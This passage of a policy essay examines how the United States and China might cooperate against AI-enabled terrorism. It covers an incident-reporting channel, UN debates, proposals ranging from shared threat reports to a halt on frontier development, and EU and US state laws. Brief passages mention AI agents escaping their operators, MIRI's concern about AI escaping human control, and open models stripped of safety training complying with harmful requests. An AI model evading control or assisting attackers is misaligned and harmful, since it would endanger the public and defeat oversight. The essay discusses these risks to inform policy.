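When the catastrophe would cause a loss of 800, each country does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and lose 8, although they could have lost nothing. They share an interest in restraint, but they would need an agreement that each could verify the other was keeping.

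When the loss from the catastrophe would be 1,200, even a selfish government does better not to publish first. Each will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If that trust fails, both publish, because the second country would rather lose 12 than 22. Governments that take the danger seriously enough therefore need reassurance more than a means of punishing each other. Joint tests could move them from the first row to the second by convincing both how bad the danger is.

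### From Geneva to the incident channel

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI risks in 2023, and the early results were poor. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) draws on accounts from four people who attended the first formal talks, in Geneva in 2024. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls the agreement largely symbolic but thinks it proves that rivals can agree on unacceptable dangers.

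The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, it changed its mind in spring 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but used the term "AI", according to the two statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

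Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had discussed a formal channel for communicating about uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). But the White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the United States and China would each first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other, and find technical staff to handle the warnings. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September result may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

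Progress since then has been modest. Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) gives the same account. It describes the alert channel as still in development on 12 November.

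The channel seems better suited to an AI agent that escapes its operators than to a despairing man with a downloaded model. But it could help in a dangerous case Chan describes, in which an attacker strikes the United States or China and makes the attack appear to come from the other. Fear of retaliation would not stop an attacker who did not care about surviving. If officials in Washington and Beijing could quickly compare evidence, though, he would be less likely to start a war between them, and the harm might be limited to what he could do himself.

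### Where the common interest runs out

Even states that sponsor armed groups have good reason to keep contagious weapons away from them, because a sponsor wants a partner that can hurt its enemies and will stop when told to. Conventional weapons are different. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the Houthis, whom Iran supports, used an Anthropic programming tool to write guidance software for a rocket. Iran had no obvious reason to regret that. By contrast, The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Pushes Global Response to AI Terrorism Threat* reports that Saudi Arabia's ambassador to the UN pointed to Yemen when he called for international cooperation against terrorists' use of AI.

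Governments also disagree about which groups are terrorists. In September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington, Security Council members prepared their first joint statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions reports of tense negotiations over naming particular groups and over new language about technology. Resolution 1540 avoided the dispute over groups by banning certain weapons for all non-state actors. An agreement on AI could do the same by naming the most dangerous capabilities rather than particular groups.

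Competition over open models is a harder problem. A Chinese company that cannot match OpenAI's sales can still win users around the world by giving its model away, and American companies publish open models too. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, wants cooperation to focus on specific high-risk uses and avoid broad limits on the spread of AI, because such limits could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. That concern is fair for most models, but openly releasing a model that could guide a beginner through making a virus is itself the high-risk step.

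Qi would build trust through small practical steps. O'Hanlon doubts that these will be enough unless the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement both can accept. If cooperation on misuse has to wait for that, it may take decades. Nuclear history supports Qi's approach, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while arming opposite sides in Vietnam. But those two governments were restraining the spread of a technology that very few countries could make, which was easier than restraining software.

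### How much can one defector undo?

The main proposals differ in how many countries they need and in what happens when one refuses.

| Proposal | Who must take part | What a single defector undoes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat reports | Any two governments or companies that trust each other | Little by staying out, much by leaking or abusing the reports |
| Common safety tests and limits | Every country with a developer near the frontier | Most of the benefit, if it permits a dangerous open model |
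| Chip tracking | The few countries that make advanced chips, and their main customers | Little if it only imports chips, much if it makes them |
| An AI counterpart to Resolution 1540 | All five permanent Council members must accept it, then every state must enforce it | Everything by a veto, or part of it by sheltering a lax company |
| A halt to frontier development | Every country that could train a leading model | Nearly everything, if it keeps going and its model spreads |

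*Shared threat reports* are the easiest to start. Chan suggests that the two countries exchange information about people who try to misuse AI, such as their patterns of behaviour and likely aims. Sharing helps even if only some take part. In the earlier example, an attacker with accounts at three companies had an 88 per cent chance of getting the one answer he needed. His chance would fall to 75 per cent if two of the companies told each other whom they had banned, and to 50 per cent if all three did.

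Governments would find it difficult to decide what to put in the reports they share with each other. The biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September involved working scientists, and in one of them a military institute was to carry out the experiments. If Anthropic's government reported such a case to the scientists' own government, it might be warning the people responsible. A repressive state could also use the exchange of reports to hunt dissidents. Reports about individuals with no state connection would be safer to share, and these are the most relevant to the threat from lone attackers.

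*Common safety tests* would let governments compare models, but would protect people only if governments acted on the results. Chan wants shared limits on answers about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, so that attackers cannot simply switch to the least restrictive system. Tech Against Terrorism's tests give some idea of how much attackers could gain by switching. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that the organisation scored Claude at 98 out of 100 for safety and Grok, the lowest of the four major chatbots, at 83. The comparison was imperfect because the testers used a more advanced, paid version of Claude. The gap was larger between these products and two open models whose safety training had been removed, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, according to The Media Line.

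A determined attacker would therefore still get the model he wanted under an agreement among nearly all developers, though the agreement could delay him. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange testing methods. If they also exchanged results, they could notice sooner when an open model is about to become dangerous.

*Chip tracking* needs fewer participants because few companies can design or make the best chips. If one importing country ignored smuggling, some chips would get through, but secretly assembling thousands of them would still be difficult. A country that makes its own chips could ignore the scheme, and China is trying to become one. The American and Chinese governments would also both have to trust the tracking device, and Chinese officials are suspicious of the technology. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain whether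 its chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions.

*An AI counterpart to Resolution 1540* would oblige every state to keep the most dangerous AI abilities from non-state actors. Zheng wants an agreement between China and the United States to grow into such a system worldwide, and suggests starting with the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025) notes that officials have mostly discussed the spread of AI in connection with autonomous weapons, and that its other risks remain "relatively underexplored".

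UN interest in the subject grew quickly in September 2026. On 22 September the research organisation FAR.AI brought together UN officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts in New York to discuss radicalisation and the risk that chatbots will help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to FAR.AI's *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cyberattack easier to get, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which describes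 the meeting, places the American and Chinese positions at opposite ends of the debate.

The American position alone makes a binding resolution unlikely for now, because the United States has a veto. A new resolution would also have to define the forbidden abilities precisely enough for a judge to apply, and testers cannot yet agree on which models have them. Some states would fail to enforce it because they lack money or experts. At the August 2025 meeting on Resolution 1540, Sierra Leone and South Korea stressed the need for technical help. South Korea had helped to finance the 1540 committee's activities, including a workshop in Nigeria. Such help is cheap and would leave fewer places where an attacker could find an unguarded laboratory.

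*A halt to frontier development* is the most demanding proposal. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argue for it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The first step would be an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions governments would need to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. Later, all countries would stop developing the most advanced systems until researchers had good reason to be confident that continuing was safe, which might take decades.

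Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high if governments leave AI companies mostly alone, and low under a halt. They also rate it low under two alternatives, a single American national project and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another. They prefer a halt mainly because of the danger that AI systems will escape human control. Someone worried only about terrorists could accept their ratings and choose a less drastic policy, although Barnett and Scher warn that both alternatives carry a high risk of war.

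A halt would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded, but it would prevent stronger ones from following if every capable country complied. The Off Switch seems worth having even for people who oppose a halt, because a government that can find and stop large training projects has more choices in an emergency. That power could be abused, so it would matter a great deal who controlled it.

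### What the law already requires of AI companies

Triolo's first condition for an incident channel is that companies must report to their own government. That depends on domestic law, which several governments have started to write.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to assess. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluations, order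 a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. If the model is open-weight, such an order would deter the company more than an attacker, who could keep any copy he had already downloaded.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The listed dangers include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident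 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to a million dollars per violation.

New York's *RAISE Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would protect a developer from lawsuits over mass deaths if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Lawsuits can punish a company even when the attacker is dead, so broad protection from them would remove one of the company's reasons to be careful.

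These laws have two gaps that matter for stopping lone attackers. First, they mostly concern what a model can do or has done, and do not clearly require a company to report a user who is planning an attack. OpenAI's decision in 2025 not to tell the police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker would probably not have broken the California law, had it been in force. Second, the laws cover models based on how much computing power was used to train them. California's threshold is ten times the European one, and as smaller models improve, more of the dangerous ones will fall below both.

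Federal rules are much more limited. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered burdensome, and Congress had not replaced them with a national law. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could still find weaknesses that a company had missed or ignored. But a company that disliked the findings could leave the accord, and developers who never signed, including the Chinese makers of the leading open models, have no obligations under it.

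Congress may take up the subject in 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. She made the promise when the Government Accountability Office published its chatbot tests, telling reporters that "we need to act now", CBS News reports. The committee can hold a hearing without the House of Representatives or the president, but a new law would need the House's approval and normally the signature of a president who vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. Senators could use the hearing to question AI companies under oath about how many users they have banned for planning violence and how many of those they reported to the police.
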